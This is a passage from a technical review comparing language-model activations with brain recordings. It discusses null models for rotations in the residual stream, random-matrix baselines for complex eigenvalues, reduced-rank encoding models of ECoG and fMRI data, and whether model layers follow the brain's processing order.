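This direction turns by an average of about 64 degrees (90/√2) per sublayer. A path of 64 points has 62 such changes of direction, which add up to about 11 full turns. The measured average was 10.74 turns.

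The close agreement may be partly luck. Llama's updates grow with depth and differ in size between attention and the feed-forward network. Taking slopes from the next sublayer alone would also lower the expected number of loops to about 8. Still, a unit that followed no orbit would produce roughly as many loops as reported.

Fernando and Guitchounts do not state whether they recomputed the slopes for their shuffled control, which made about zero turns. With recomputed slopes, the expected count would have been about 15, because the shuffled signal would have jumped up and down even more than the original. A count of zero fits a control that shuffled the pairs while each activation kept its original slope. A positive slope would then no longer mean that the next activation is higher, so the control would lack the link that makes every signal circle. Almost any ordinary signal would make more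 turns than this control.

A better null model would keep the size of each unit's updates but choose their signs at random, then add up the updates and recompute the slopes. This would preserve the growth with depth and the difference between attention and feed-forward updates. If Llama's units turned less often than those in the null model, it would mean that successive updates tend to reinforce each other, while more frequent turns would mean that they tend to cancel.

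### Most eigenvalues of a random matrix are complex

A random matrix would have about the same share of complex eigenvalues as Fernando and Guitchounts found in trained transformers. In their 2026 paper, they report that 98% of Jacobian eigenvalues are in complex pairs, and conclude from this that the models route information through rotating modes at every depth. A real n × n matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has only about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. That is 51 for Llama's 4,096 units and 40 for Gemma's 2,560, which leaves about 98.8% and 98.4% complex. The identity matrix in the Jacobian does not change this, because it adds 1 to every eigenvalue and leaves the imaginary parts unchanged.

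The percentage also ignores how much each mode rotates. Fernando and Guitchounts counted an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part exceeded one millionth. An eigenvalue of 1 + 0.01i, which rotates its plane by about 0.6 degrees, therefore counts as much as an eigenvalue of i, which rotates its plane by 90 degrees. Before training, OLMo's eigenvalues beyond the first layer clustered tightly around 1, so they would have produced little rotation even if nearly all were complex. Training spread them out. The rotation angles before and after training would be more informative than the share of complex eigenvalues.

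Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a measure of this kind in *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*. They fitted a matrix that predicts a neural population's activity about 0.23 seconds ahead, then calculated how far each mode turns while it shrinks to a tenth of its initial strength. For example, a mode that shrinks by 10% and turns by 0.1 radians at each step takes about 22 steps to shrink that far and completes about a third of a turn in that time.

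In mice sitting or running in the dark without a task, the modes hardly rotated. In simulated networks with random connections, they rotated substantially unless the connections were symmetric, meaning that any two units influenced each other equally. The resting mouse activity therefore differs from what random, asymmetric connections would produce, but the 98% figure for transformers does not. The two analyses are not equivalent, because the mouse matrix describes how activity changes over time and the transformer matrix describes how a disturbance passes through a layer. Pachitariu and colleagues also found rotation in recordings from animals performing tasks, including monkeys making reaching movements, and suspect that it comes partly from the structure of the task.

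### The bottleneck survives better controls

Chance also narrows a product of matrices. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many of them compounds the differences. For L independent Gaussian matrices of size n, with L much smaller than n, the effective rank of the product is approximately

n × exp(−(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(L + 1))).

By chance, 32 matrices of size 4,096 would give an effective rank of about 187, so a value well below 4,096 is unsurprising. Llama's value of 6.7 is still far below 187. OLMo's effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 after, so the architecture alone does not explain the bottleneck either.

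In another control, Fernando and Guitchounts kept the eigenvalues and the non-normal part of every layer's Jacobian but placed them on randomly chosen axes. The effective rank rose from 7.1 to 16.5 in Llama and from 55.5 to 305 in OLMo. Most of the bottleneck in Llama therefore comes from the structure within each layer, while in OLMo it depends heavily on how the axes of different layers line up. Removing the identity matrix before altering the non-normal part, then adding it back, gave almost the same results as altering the full Jacobian. So the bottleneck is a real effect of training, at least for the isolated tokens in this calculation.

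Groups of correlated units explained the Jacobian better than random groups did, but this advantage was larger in OLMo before training than in any trained model, so training did not create it. The link between a unit's position among the groups and its amplification did come from training, since the untrained network lacked it.

### Phantom oscillations and rotations in the brain

Neuroscientists have had similar disputes about their own recordings. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA can produce oscillating components from signals that do not oscillate, if the signals are smooth or have the same shape but occur at different times. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, compare the effect to a filter that keeps only slow changes. Very different signals can look alike after such a filter, and they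 can also have similar principal components. Photographs are smooth in the sense that neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness, so PCA gives wave-like patterns for them too.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifted signals. Suppose that every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i does so with a small time shift s_i. Its activity is then approximately

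a_i z(t + s_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i s_i z′(t),

where a_i is the strength of its response and z′ is the slope of the signal. Without the shifts, one component would describe the whole population. With them, PCA finds a second component that resembles the slope. Plotting the two against each other gives a loop for the same reason as in Llama's units. Such shifts can arise when researchers combine neurons from different sessions, because an animal does not respond at exactly the same moment each time.

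Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, made a related criticism of the rotations in the motor cortex. They reanalysed 218 of the neurons that Churchland and colleagues had recorded during 108 kinds of reach, and found that the neurons peaked in roughly the same order whatever the reach. When they divided the neurons into groups that peaked early, in the middle and late, and plotted the three groups' average activities against one another, they got curved paths much like the published rotations.

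They then simulated neurons whose only property in common with motor cortex was that they fired in a fixed order. Each neuron's activity was a bell-shaped bump of random height that peaked slightly later than the previous neuron's. Lebedev and colleagues analyzed this activity with jPCA, the method that Churchland and colleagues used to find rotations. jPCA begins by subtracting each neuron's average over all the reaches, to remove any rotation that is the same for every reach. It returned noise when the sequence started at the same time in every simulated reach, but found rotations when the sequence started earlier in half of them. It found no rotations if all the neurons peaked together.

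These simulations show that jPCA can find rotations in a mere sequence of activity, even after the subtraction, if the timing varies between reaches. Neurons can fire in sequence for many reasons, such as exciting one another, receiving a common input or belonging to successive stages of processing. Lebedev and colleagues argue that jPCA would find rotations even in neurons combined from different monkeys, even though those neurons could not form one circuit.

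Another of their arguments is weaker. They used regression to turn the same recordings into a circle and a figure of eight, and both fits worked, even on reaches they had left out. This result does not show that the jPCA fit is equally arbitrary, because regression weights can be chosen to fit any target curve, whereas jPCA has to predict how the population's state changes from the state itself. With six components, jPCA's rotation matrix has only 15 free numbers.

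Lebedev and colleagues acknowledge that Michaels and colleagues (2016) also found rotations in simulated sequences but reached the opposite conclusion, favouring a dynamical explanation of the motor cortex. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* supports that explanation without relying on rotations. It tests whether a recording is simpler to describe with a few patterns across neurons or a few patterns across conditions. In idealised linear models, patterns across neurons give the simpler description when activity reflects outside variables, and patterns across conditions do so when it reflects the population's own dynamics. Visual cortex recordings were simpler to describe with patterns across neurons, and motor cortex recordings with patterns across conditions. Among existing models of the motor cortex, only dynamical ones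 matched the recordings.

### Surrogate data and random networks

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a more general test of whether a population pattern is a by-product of simpler features. Li's *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits* lists these features as the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time and the correlations between neurons. The method generates surrogate recordings that have the same features as the real recording but are otherwise as random as possible. If the real recording shows a stronger rotation than nearly all the surrogates, the simpler features do not explain the rotation. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applied this test to recordings from the motor cortex of people with paralysis while they spoke.

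Researchers can make the test stricter by matching the surrogate data to more features of the recordings. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* used three kinds of surrogate. The first matched the average activity and the covariance over time, and the others matched further covariances as well. A pattern may be stronger in the recordings than in the loosest surrogates and still be a by-product of correlations that only the stricter ones preserve.

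Whether a rotation is significant also depends on the number of signals. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* found significant rotations in neural populations, but they were no longer significant when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had muscle or movement signals. A nonsignificant result from few signals is therefore weak evidence that a rotation is absent. The paper's feedback explanation also means that a genuine rotation need not come from the motor cortex alone.

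Passing the test also doesn't fully answer Lebedev and colleagues' objection. The surrogates preserve correlations over time and between neurons separately, but not how the two combine. A fixed firing order is one such combination, because it specifies when each neuron is active relative to the others. A population with a fixed order and variable timing could therefore pass the test without having the dynamics that Churchland and colleagues propose. Surrogates that kept the firing order and varied only the timing would test this objection more directly.

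A random network is another useful null model for the brain, particularly for the slow decline in variance described in the second section. Pachitariu and colleagues simulated units with random symmetric connections and independent noise, and scaled the connections almost to the point where activity would grow without limit. The variance of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n^(2/3). In recordings of spontaneous activity in the mouse cortex and across the mouse brain, the exponent was between 0.7 and 0.85. Shuffling each neuron's activity in time substantially lowered the exponent, so the pattern depends on coordination between neurons.

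With 10,000 neurons and an exponent of 2/3, explaining half the variance takes about 1,500 components. Random connections can thus produce many dimensions along with a few strong, slow modes, without any learning, so a power law is poor evidence that a brain and a language model have learned the same thing. But the exponent depends on the kind of randomness, and asymmetric connections gave one of about 1.25. Hippocampal recordings had exponents of only 0.4 to 0.5, which shuffling hardly changed.

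### What each null model can exclude

A pattern can pass one control and fail another, because each control preserves different features of the data.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it can exclude | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled layers | The activations, in a random order | A pattern that would appear in any order | The smoothness of any running sum |
| Matched random walk | The starting vector and the size of each update | A pattern that unrelated updates would produce | Simple drift, or relations between updates that the architecture creates |
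| Untrained network | The architecture | A pattern that exists before training | Side effects of training, such as longer vectors and outlier units |
| Surrogate data | Average activity and chosen covariances | A by-product of those features | A fixed sequence, or a pattern with a different cause |

For paths through a transformer, the most important missing control is the matched random walk, which keeps the lengths of the trained network's updates but randomizes their directions. Comparing the path with this walk can show whether the directions matter. An untrained network cannot replace it, because training changes both the lengths and the directions of the updates. If trained updates grew longer with depth, the path would change shape even if their directions were random. Analysts could also generate surrogate data from a table of passages, layers and units, much as neuroscientists do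 for conditions, times and neurons.

Comparing a brain with a model can also produce a strong correlation between unrelated random paths. Suppose a brain recording drifts at random for a second after a word, and a model's residual stream drifts at random through its layers. The first component of each path follows half a cosine wave. After the analyst stretches the paths to the same length, their first components have a correlation close to 1 or −1, although neither system carries any information about the other. The analyst could detect this by matching the recording with the model's path for a different word, because the correlation would be just as strong.

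## How many dimensions of a language model are needed to predict brain activity?

Matching the shapes of two paths can make unrelated systems look alike. An encoding model is a harder test because it must predict a person's brain activity in response to text not used to fit it. If its predictions are accurate, researchers can measure how many directions of the residual stream it needs and check whether these are the directions along which the language model's activations vary most.

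### How an encoding model works

Participants in these experiments usually listen to a story. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) played a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words to ten patients with epilepsy and recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the surface of the brain, a method called electrocorticography (ECoG).

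The researchers gave the transcript to a language model and stored the residual-stream vector for every word at every layer. The model had the preceding words as context. When the model split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

Next, they aligned the words with the recording by taking the strength of the signal between 70 and 200 cycles per second at 161 moments around each word, from two seconds before it began to two seconds after. They fitted a separate model for each moment. fMRI needs a different alignment because one scan covers several words and blood flow lags behind neural activity. *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (Antonello, Vo and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses four copies of the features in its regression, delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds.

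The regression itself is usually ridge regression. If X is the table of word vectors and y is the activity at one electrode, it finds the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖².

The first term is the prediction error and the second penalises large weights. The penalty is essential when there are more units than words. The widest model Hong and colleagues tested has 8,192-coordinate vectors, so without a penalty infinitely many sets of weights would fit 5,000 words perfectly, and most would be useless for predicting activity for new words. Researchers choose α by trying several values within the training data.

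Finally, Hong and colleagues tested the predictions on held-out data. They cut the podcast into ten continuous stretches, fitted the weights on nine and predicted brain activity in the tenth, then repeated this until each stretch had served as the test. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity. Splitting the words at random instead would inflate the score, because neighbouring words have similar vectors and similar brain activity.

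A linear encoding model predicts the activity of one electrode at one moment from a word's position along a single direction in the residual stream, given by the weight vector w. The model therefore always uses exactly one dimension, however many units have non-zero weights. The number of dimensions is informative only across many electrodes or moments, where it measures how many independent directions are needed to predict all of them.

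### A map of a hundred representations

Antonello and colleagues looked for low-dimensional structure among 100 representations of the same text, including fixed word vectors, every layer of several language and translation models, and the outputs of tools that label grammar. For each representation, they trained a linear network to compress ordinary word vectors into 20 numbers and predict the representation from those numbers. They then measured how well each set of 20 numbers predicted the other 99 representations, relative to the other sets. This gave a 100-by-100 table in which related representations had similar entries.

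The first dimension explained 22% of the variance in this table, and the second explained 10%. The first dimension ran from word vectors, through the language models' layers, towards the vector of the next word.

The researchers also built an encoding model from each representation for five people who had listened to about five hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. This gave 100 maps, one per representation, of how well it predicted each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. They held out two representations at a time and tried to match them to their maps, using only relations learned from the other 98. They matched every representation to its own map in more than 90% of its pairings. This is good evidence that the table reflects something about brain responses, though the 98 usually included neighbouring layers of the same network, which made the matching easier.

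Each point in this analysis is a whole representation, such as one layer of GPT-2. The 22% and 10% figures describe how representations differ from one another, so they don't show how many directions within a single layer are needed to predict brain activity.

### Forcing the prediction through a few directions

Reduced-rank regression addresses that question. It predicts all recording sites at once, but only through k directions:

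Y ≈ X A B.

Here Y is the activity at all sites. The k columns of A are directions in the residual stream, and the k rows of B are patterns across the sites, so each direction predicts one activity mode. With residual-stream vectors of 4,096 coordinates and recordings from 1,200 sites, an ordinary regression has about 4.9 million weights, while A and B together have about 106,000 when k = 20.

Neuroscientists already use low-rank prediction between populations of neurons within the brain. According to *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations*, the method finds a "communication subspace", the patterns in one population that vary together with patterns in another, and leaves out activity private to each. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* predicts that the dimensionality of the subspace between two visual areas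 depends on the frequency of the signal and the contrast of the image.

*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) applied the method to three public datasets. The first, the Podcast dataset, contains ECoG from nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast. The second contains recordings from electrodes deep in the brains of three people who watched the film *Cars 2*, which has about 8,000 words of speech. The third contains fMRI from eight people who listened to stories in five sessions.

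The researchers took vectors from five depths of GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa Large. The first four predict the next word, while RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words. As a sixth condition, the researchers used a GPT-2 with random weights.

For each layer, Paris and Finn first fitted a ridge regression to all sites. They found the k strongest patterns in the predicted activity and traced them back to k directions in the residual stream. They then kept only the word vectors' positions along these directions, fitted a new ridge regression and scored it on held-out data. For comparison, they did the same with the k leading principal components of the word vectors, computed without brain data.

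To decide when k was large enough, Paris and Finn took the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the scores across sites. The saturation rank is the smallest k at which all five percentiles reach 99% of their own maximum. Using percentiles prevents a few well-predicted sites from determining the result. They ignored any percentile that never exceeded a correlation of 0.005. Without this floor, the saturation ranks of some layers rose by about 1,000.

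Reduced-rank regression needed tens of directions to reach 99% of maximum performance in all three datasets, with a mean of 20 in the Podcast data. PCA generally needed hundreds. The gap narrowed at lower thresholds, but reduced-rank regression needed fewer directions at every threshold tested.

Paris and Finn summarise this as 1–3% of the model's dimensions, but 20 directions are 2.6% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and only 0.5% of Llama's 4,096. The count is approximate because they interpolated between tested values of k, each roughly double the last.

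A few directions often predicted held-out activity better than the full vectors did. The ridge penalty offers a likely explanation. Along a principal component whose squared values sum to s², ridge regression multiplies the ordinary regression weight by

s² / (s² + α).

With 1,000 words and a penalty of α = 1,000, a component with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its weight, one with a variance of 1 keeps 50%, and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps 9%. A penalty strong enough to suppress thousands of useless components therefore also suppresses useful ones with little variance, but a weaker penalty is enough once the useless components are removed.

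### Large variance, no prediction

A case with four words shows how PCA and reduced-rank regression can disagree.

| Word | Position on direction A | Position on direction B | Activity at site 1 | Activity at site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | −10 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | −10 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Direction A has a variance of 100 and direction B has a variance of 1, so the first principal component is A, which holds 99% of the variance. But A is uncorrelated with both sites, while B predicts both perfectly. Predicting the sites therefore takes two directions with PCA but only one with reduced-rank regression. If the stream had another 98 unrelated directions with variances between 1 and 100, PCA would need all 100 directions and reduced-rank regression would still need one.

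The real gap is smaller but in the same direction. A model's strongest modes differ from the directions that best predict brain activity, so comparing the 20 strongest modes of a residual stream with the 20 strongest modes of a brain recording could miss much of the information they share. The outlier units described in the third section may fill some of the leading components, but there are too few of them to explain a difference of hundreds.

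A few hundred principal components out of thousands recover nearly the full score, so the brain-predictive subspace must lie mostly within them, in directions of moderate variance.

### What keeps the number low?

Paris and Finn found low ranks in all their model conditions, including the untrained GPT-2, which is a reason for caution in interpreting those ranks. Random weights still give every word its own vector, so the residual stream contains information about which word the person heard. A quarter of the way through the network, the untrained model significantly predicted 316,842 fMRI voxels, compared with 342,502 for the trained model. In the Podcast data, the untrained model predicted 197 electrodes and the trained model predicted 435.

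The number of significant sites does not measure how good the predictions are. Hong and colleagues found that, at every layer, a trained model scored much higher than the same model with random weights. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) also found that untrained models predicted brain activity very poorly. Training improves the prediction, but a low rank can occur without training, so it is not a sign that a model has learned language as people do.

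The recordings may also limit the rank. If every electrode picked up the same signal, one direction would be enough to predict them all, whatever the model contained. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used fMRI recordings of eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times. Tuckute and colleagues had earlier found that two principal components across voxels captured most of the variance that generalised in these recordings. One followed how hard a sentence was to process and the other how concrete its meaning was. Because the responses have only two strong components, an encoding model cannot need many strong directions to predict them.

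Noise can hide directions that explain only a little brain activity. Including such a direction adds weights to estimate, and with limited data the errors in those weights can outweigh the gain. The held-out score then falls, so the direction does not count towards the rank.

The 99% criterion can miss dimensions that each explain little variance. Explained variance is proportional to the square of the correlation, so 99% of the best correlation corresponds to 98% of the best explained variance. If the predictable activity had infinitely many components, with variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the first 30 would hold 98% of the total variance, so the criterion would give a rank of about 30.

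Paris and Finn leave open whether the limit comes from coarse recordings or from information that the brain has and the models lack. Repeating the analysis with increasing amounts of data from the same people would help settle this. If the rank kept rising, as the number of modes did with longer recordings of the macaque visual cortex, the rank of 20 would reflect the experiment more than the brain or the model.

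### Other people and other texts

To test whether the directions fitted only one person's noise, Paris and Finn learned them from all but one participant, then fitted new weights from those directions to the remaining participant's activity. The transferred directions again reached nearly the full score with only tens of dimensions. In the Podcast and fMRI data, they needed about as many dimensions as directions learned with the held-out participant's data. The difference in dimensions was larger for *Cars 2*, where only two participants were left to learn from.

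This test transferred only the directions. The weights that link them to electrodes or voxels came from the new person's data, so the result does not show that the same patterns of brain activity appear in everyone.

Transfer between datasets was weaker. For each of the six possible transfers, Paris and Finn measured how quickly the score approached its maximum as they added directions. The score approached its maximum more slowly with directions from another dataset than with directions from the same one, but faster than with transferred principal components.

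Part of the loss comes from the texts. Principal components, which depend only on the text and the model, also worked less well on a new dataset. Across models, layers and pairs of datasets, the loss for principal components had a correlation of 0.58 with the loss for brain-predictive directions, so it leaves about two thirds of the variation in that loss unexplained.

### What the predictive directions contain

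Paris and Finn trained decoders to read properties of each word from the brain-predictive subspace and from a PCA subspace with the same number of dimensions. A word's position in its sentence and the model's uncertainty about the next word were easier to read from the brain-predictive subspace in all three datasets. A word's concreteness was easier to read from it only in the fMRI data.

The full profiles of these advantages agreed well between the two electrode datasets, with a correlation of 0.70, but neither agreed with the fMRI profile (correlations of −0.11 and −0.12). Paris and Finn take the agreement between the electrode datasets as a sign that the method finds real structure. The disagreement with fMRI means that a model has no single subspace that predicts brain activity. The directions depend on the kind of recording, perhaps because electrodes track individual words while an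 fMRI response blends several seconds of speech.

Even a property that is easy to decode from the brain-predictive subspace may not drive the brain response. Loudness was easier to decode from this subspace than from the PCA subspace, although the models received only a transcript. Some features of the text must vary with loudness, and the regression kept them because people's brains respond to the sound.

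Lewis, Pitkow and Wehbe (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Encoding Models Decompose Natural Speech Comprehension Processes*, encountered this problem with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Three people listened to stories with about 58,000 words. Each component of the encoding model combined one direction in the activations of Llama 2 7B, one time course over the 800 milliseconds after a word, and one pattern across 306 sensors:

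F(d, n, c) = Σ_r α_r · D_r(d) · E_r(n) · C_r(c),

where d is the delay, n the dimension of the word vector and c the sensor. The researchers had already reduced the word vectors to 665 principal components. A full regression has 40 × 665 × 306 weights, or about 8.1 million, while ten components have about 10,000. Models with a few components beat the full regression in all three people and roughly doubled the score in one.

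However, most of the components did not concern meaning. In the three people, the phrases with the strongest effect involved only sentence starts or punctuation for eight, nine and nine of the ten components. After the researchers removed activity that they could predict from the sound, word onsets and sentence boundaries, the counts were three, eight and nine, so the correction helped greatly in one person and hardly at all in the other two. During development, some components had turned out to reflect sound leaking into the MEG signal. Lewis and colleagues also note that each sensor picks up activity from a broad region of cortex, so low rank may come from the sensors rather than the brain.

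Other evidence gives meaning a larger role. Guo (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, broke the activations of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B into thousands of interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of dictionary Gurnee and colleagues used for character counts. Features related to meaning recovered 94% of the best encoding score on their own and did much better than other features with the same variance. Other features can still account for more than the remaining 6%, because meaning varies together with grammar and word frequency in natural text, so two sets of features can each recover most of the same score.

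Lepori and colleagues used such features to describe individual voxels. They took activations from the middle of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B and converted them into about 32,000 features. For each voxel, they selected a few features with a regression that sets most weights to zero, then used those features in a ridge regression to predict the response. They always included surprisal, a measure of how improbable a sentence's words are according to the model. An average of 18 features per voxel predicted the responses about as well as the full activations.

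Surprisal alone was enough to predict activity in voxels that responded to difficult sentences, but not in voxels that responded to abstract or concrete meanings. Of 160 voxels that responded more strongly to abstract sentences, 156 responded less when a feature for places and scenery was active, and 144 responded more when a feature for emotions and relationships was active.

The 18 features are not comparable with the 20 directions that Paris and Finn found, because within one voxel the features add up to a single direction. Across the brain's language regions, the regressions selected 828 different features, but those could still combine into a small number of directions.

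The lists of features chosen for individual voxels are also less reliable than the overall pattern. When the researchers repeated the selection on two separate halves of the sentences, 11 of the 15 most common features were the same. For a single voxel, only about a fifth of the features chosen in at least one half were chosen in both.

The feature dictionary is ordered so that its first 128 features roughly reconstruct the activations by themselves, and later ones add progressively finer detail. Those 128 general features predicted brain responses better than the other 30,000-plus combined. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller set, because searching more candidates finds more accidental matches. About 10,800 of the finer features were active in at least one sentence, so about 11 would pass a one-in-a-thousand test by chance. Still, general features also predicted responses better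 in a separate dataset of people listening to stories.

This can be consistent with the finding that dominant modes predict poorly, even though general features capture most of the activations. The 128 features can span up to 128 dimensions, and a 20-dimensional subspace can lie within that span without containing the largest principal components. Together, the two results indicate that the brain-predictive directions represent broad distinctions but lie away from the model's few strongest axes. The coarseness of fMRI may contribute by blurring out responses to finer features.

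### Layers with more dimensions predict better

The third section described a peak in intrinsic dimension in the middle layers of language models. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) tested whether the layers at this peak also predict brain activity best. It compared six language models and three speech models with fMRI from two people and with the Podcast ECoG data.

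Across the layers of the language models, intrinsic dimension and encoding score had a rank correlation of 0.90 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG. With the speech models included, the correlations fell to 0.76 and 0.43. The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension was usually the layer that best predicted brain activity, or adjacent to it. The best layer for predicting brain activity was never the last one, which always predicted the next word best.

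Both quantities also grew while the model Pythia 6.9B was being trained, with a correlation of 0.96 for fMRI. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because any two quantities that grow during training will correlate.

Features with a high intrinsic dimension can still predict brain activity poorly. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello created such features by giving each word a random vector and passing it through random nonlinear functions. The features' scores for predicting fMRI responses levelled off at about 0.04, while model layers with a lower dimension scored above 0.1. The researchers conclude that learning abstract features of language raises both the dimension and the score. When they trained a speech model to predict fMRI responses, its intrinsic dimension and the amount of meaning in its activations also rose. That training changed the brain score directly, so the experiment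 cannot show how raising the dimension alone would affect the score.

A layer can have many dimensions even if only some of them help predict brain activity. Suppose one layer represents 60 independent properties of a text and another represents 15, and a brain recording reflects 20 of the first layer's properties and 10 of the second's. The first layer has more dimensions and predicts the recording better, but its predictions use only 20 of its 60 dimensions.

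### Do larger models predict better?

*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) found that larger language models predicted fMRI responses about 15% better than smaller ones. Predictions also improved with the logarithm of the amount of fMRI data from each person.

Hong and colleagues extended the comparison to ECoG with models of 82 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Scores rose with the logarithm of model size until about 7 billion parameters and then levelled off. The trend also held for four models trained on the same text, so differences in training data do not explain it. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* also found that larger models predicted brain activity better, in a family of models that differed only in size.

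A plateau would explain why *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found no systematic gain between about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters in three model families. Hong and colleagues suspect that the largest models represent features of language too rare to occur often in a 30-minute podcast. If so, longer recordings might reveal further gains.

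Larger models also have wider vectors, which give the regression more predictors. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width. With this correction for width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

Hong and colleagues tried to remove the effect of width by reducing every model's vectors to 50 principal components. Larger models still predicted better, but all the scores were much lower. The results of Paris and Finn suggest that this is partly because 50 principal components leave out some of the directions that help predict brain activity. The procedure may also have lowered the scores, because Hong and colleagues report computing PCA separately on the training and test data. If the components differed in order or sign between the two, weights learned on the training data would not fit the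 test data.

A fairer comparison would reduce each model to the same number of brain-predictive directions, learned using only the training data. Repeating this with untrained models of the same widths would show how much of any remaining advantage comes from having more coordinates to choose from.

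## Do layers follow the same order as processing in the brain?

Researchers used most of the encoding models in the previous section to test which layer best predicts brain activity. With recordings fast enough to follow single words, they can also test when each layer predicts it best. If early layers best predict activity soon after a word begins and late layers best predict later activity, depth in the model may correspond to time in the brain.

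### One delay for each layer

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, ran this test with nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Doctors had placed 1,339 electrodes on the patients' brains for medical reasons. The researchers kept the 160 electrodes whose activity they could predict from static word vectors, which ignore context. They did not use the language model to choose electrodes, so the choice could not favour the result they were looking for. Of the 160, 93 electrodes from seven patients were in four areas that help process speech.

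The researchers took word vectors from all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL and reduced each layer to 50 principal components. They fitted a separate encoding model for every electrode, layer and delay, with delays ranging from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. They then averaged the scores within each brain area, found the delay at which each layer's score peaked, and correlated the 48 peak delays with the layer numbers.

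In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, the correlation was 0.85 for words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. Middle layers had the highest scores, but early layers tended to peak before them and late layers after them. The table gives rank correlations for all four areas. The 1,709 predicted words were each the model's top guess, and the 1,808 unpredicted words were not among its top five guesses.

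| Area | Electrodes | Predicted words | Unpredicted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The middle superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex, did not show the order for either set of words. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that it responds to speech sounds more than to whole words. The delays were most spread out in the temporal pole, where layer 1 peaked about 100 milliseconds before a word began and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after, but that result comes from only six electrodes. The researchers found similar patterns with Llama 2. *Author Correction* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2026) replaced a figure because its colours were rendered wrongly, an error that did not affect the results.

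### From the previous word to the next

A peak before a word begins could mean that the brain is anticipating the word, or it could come from the way the researchers built the vectors. A listener does not know a word before hearing it, so the researchers took each word's vector from the position of the word before it. At that position, the first layer mainly represents the previous word, and the last layer represents the model's guess about the next one. When the guess is correct, the layers shift from representing the previous word to representing the current one. The peaks could then follow the order of the layers simply because the patient heard the two words in that order.

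The timing in the temporal pole fits this explanation fairly well. Five thousand words in 30 minutes is one word every 360 milliseconds on average, so a peak 100 milliseconds before the current word starts is about 260 milliseconds after the start of the previous one. The last layer peaks 400 milliseconds after the current word starts. A shift of one word would account for 360 of the 500 milliseconds between the two peaks.

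Goldstein and colleagues tested a simple version of this alternative. They mixed the vectors of the first and last layers in gradually changing proportions to make 46 artificial layers between them, and repeated this 10,000 times. The delays followed the order of the real layers more closely than that of the artificial ones (p < 0.01). This rules out a straight-line blend of the two words, but not a network that replaces one word with the next in a less regular way. A stricter control would add static vectors for both words to every encoding model and test whether the layers still improved the prediction in the same order.

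The unpredicted words provide another test because the last layer represents a wrong guess for them. The order disappeared in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, as the alternative explanation implies, and weakened in the temporal pole, but it stayed as strong as before in the inferior frontal gyrus. The frontal result is the best evidence in this study that the order involves more than the identity of two neighbouring words, although wrong guesses often share some properties with the right word, such as its part of speech.

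### Forty-eight layers are not 48 independent tests

The residual stream is a running sum, so neighbouring layers have similar vectors and should peak at similar delays. Goldstein and colleagues calculated significance by shuffling the layer numbers 100,000 times, which destroys this similarity between neighbours, as the shuffled-layer controls in the section on null models did. If the peak delay drifted at random from one layer to the next, a straight line would still explain about 44% of its variance on average. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.66, and with 48 layers a correlation of only 0.28 passes an ordinary significance test at the 5% level.

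However, random drift would produce negative correlations as often as positive ones, and the strong correlations in this study are all positive. The exact p-values, some below one in a trillion, greatly overstate the evidence, but the shared direction is still some evidence that layers follow the brain's processing order.

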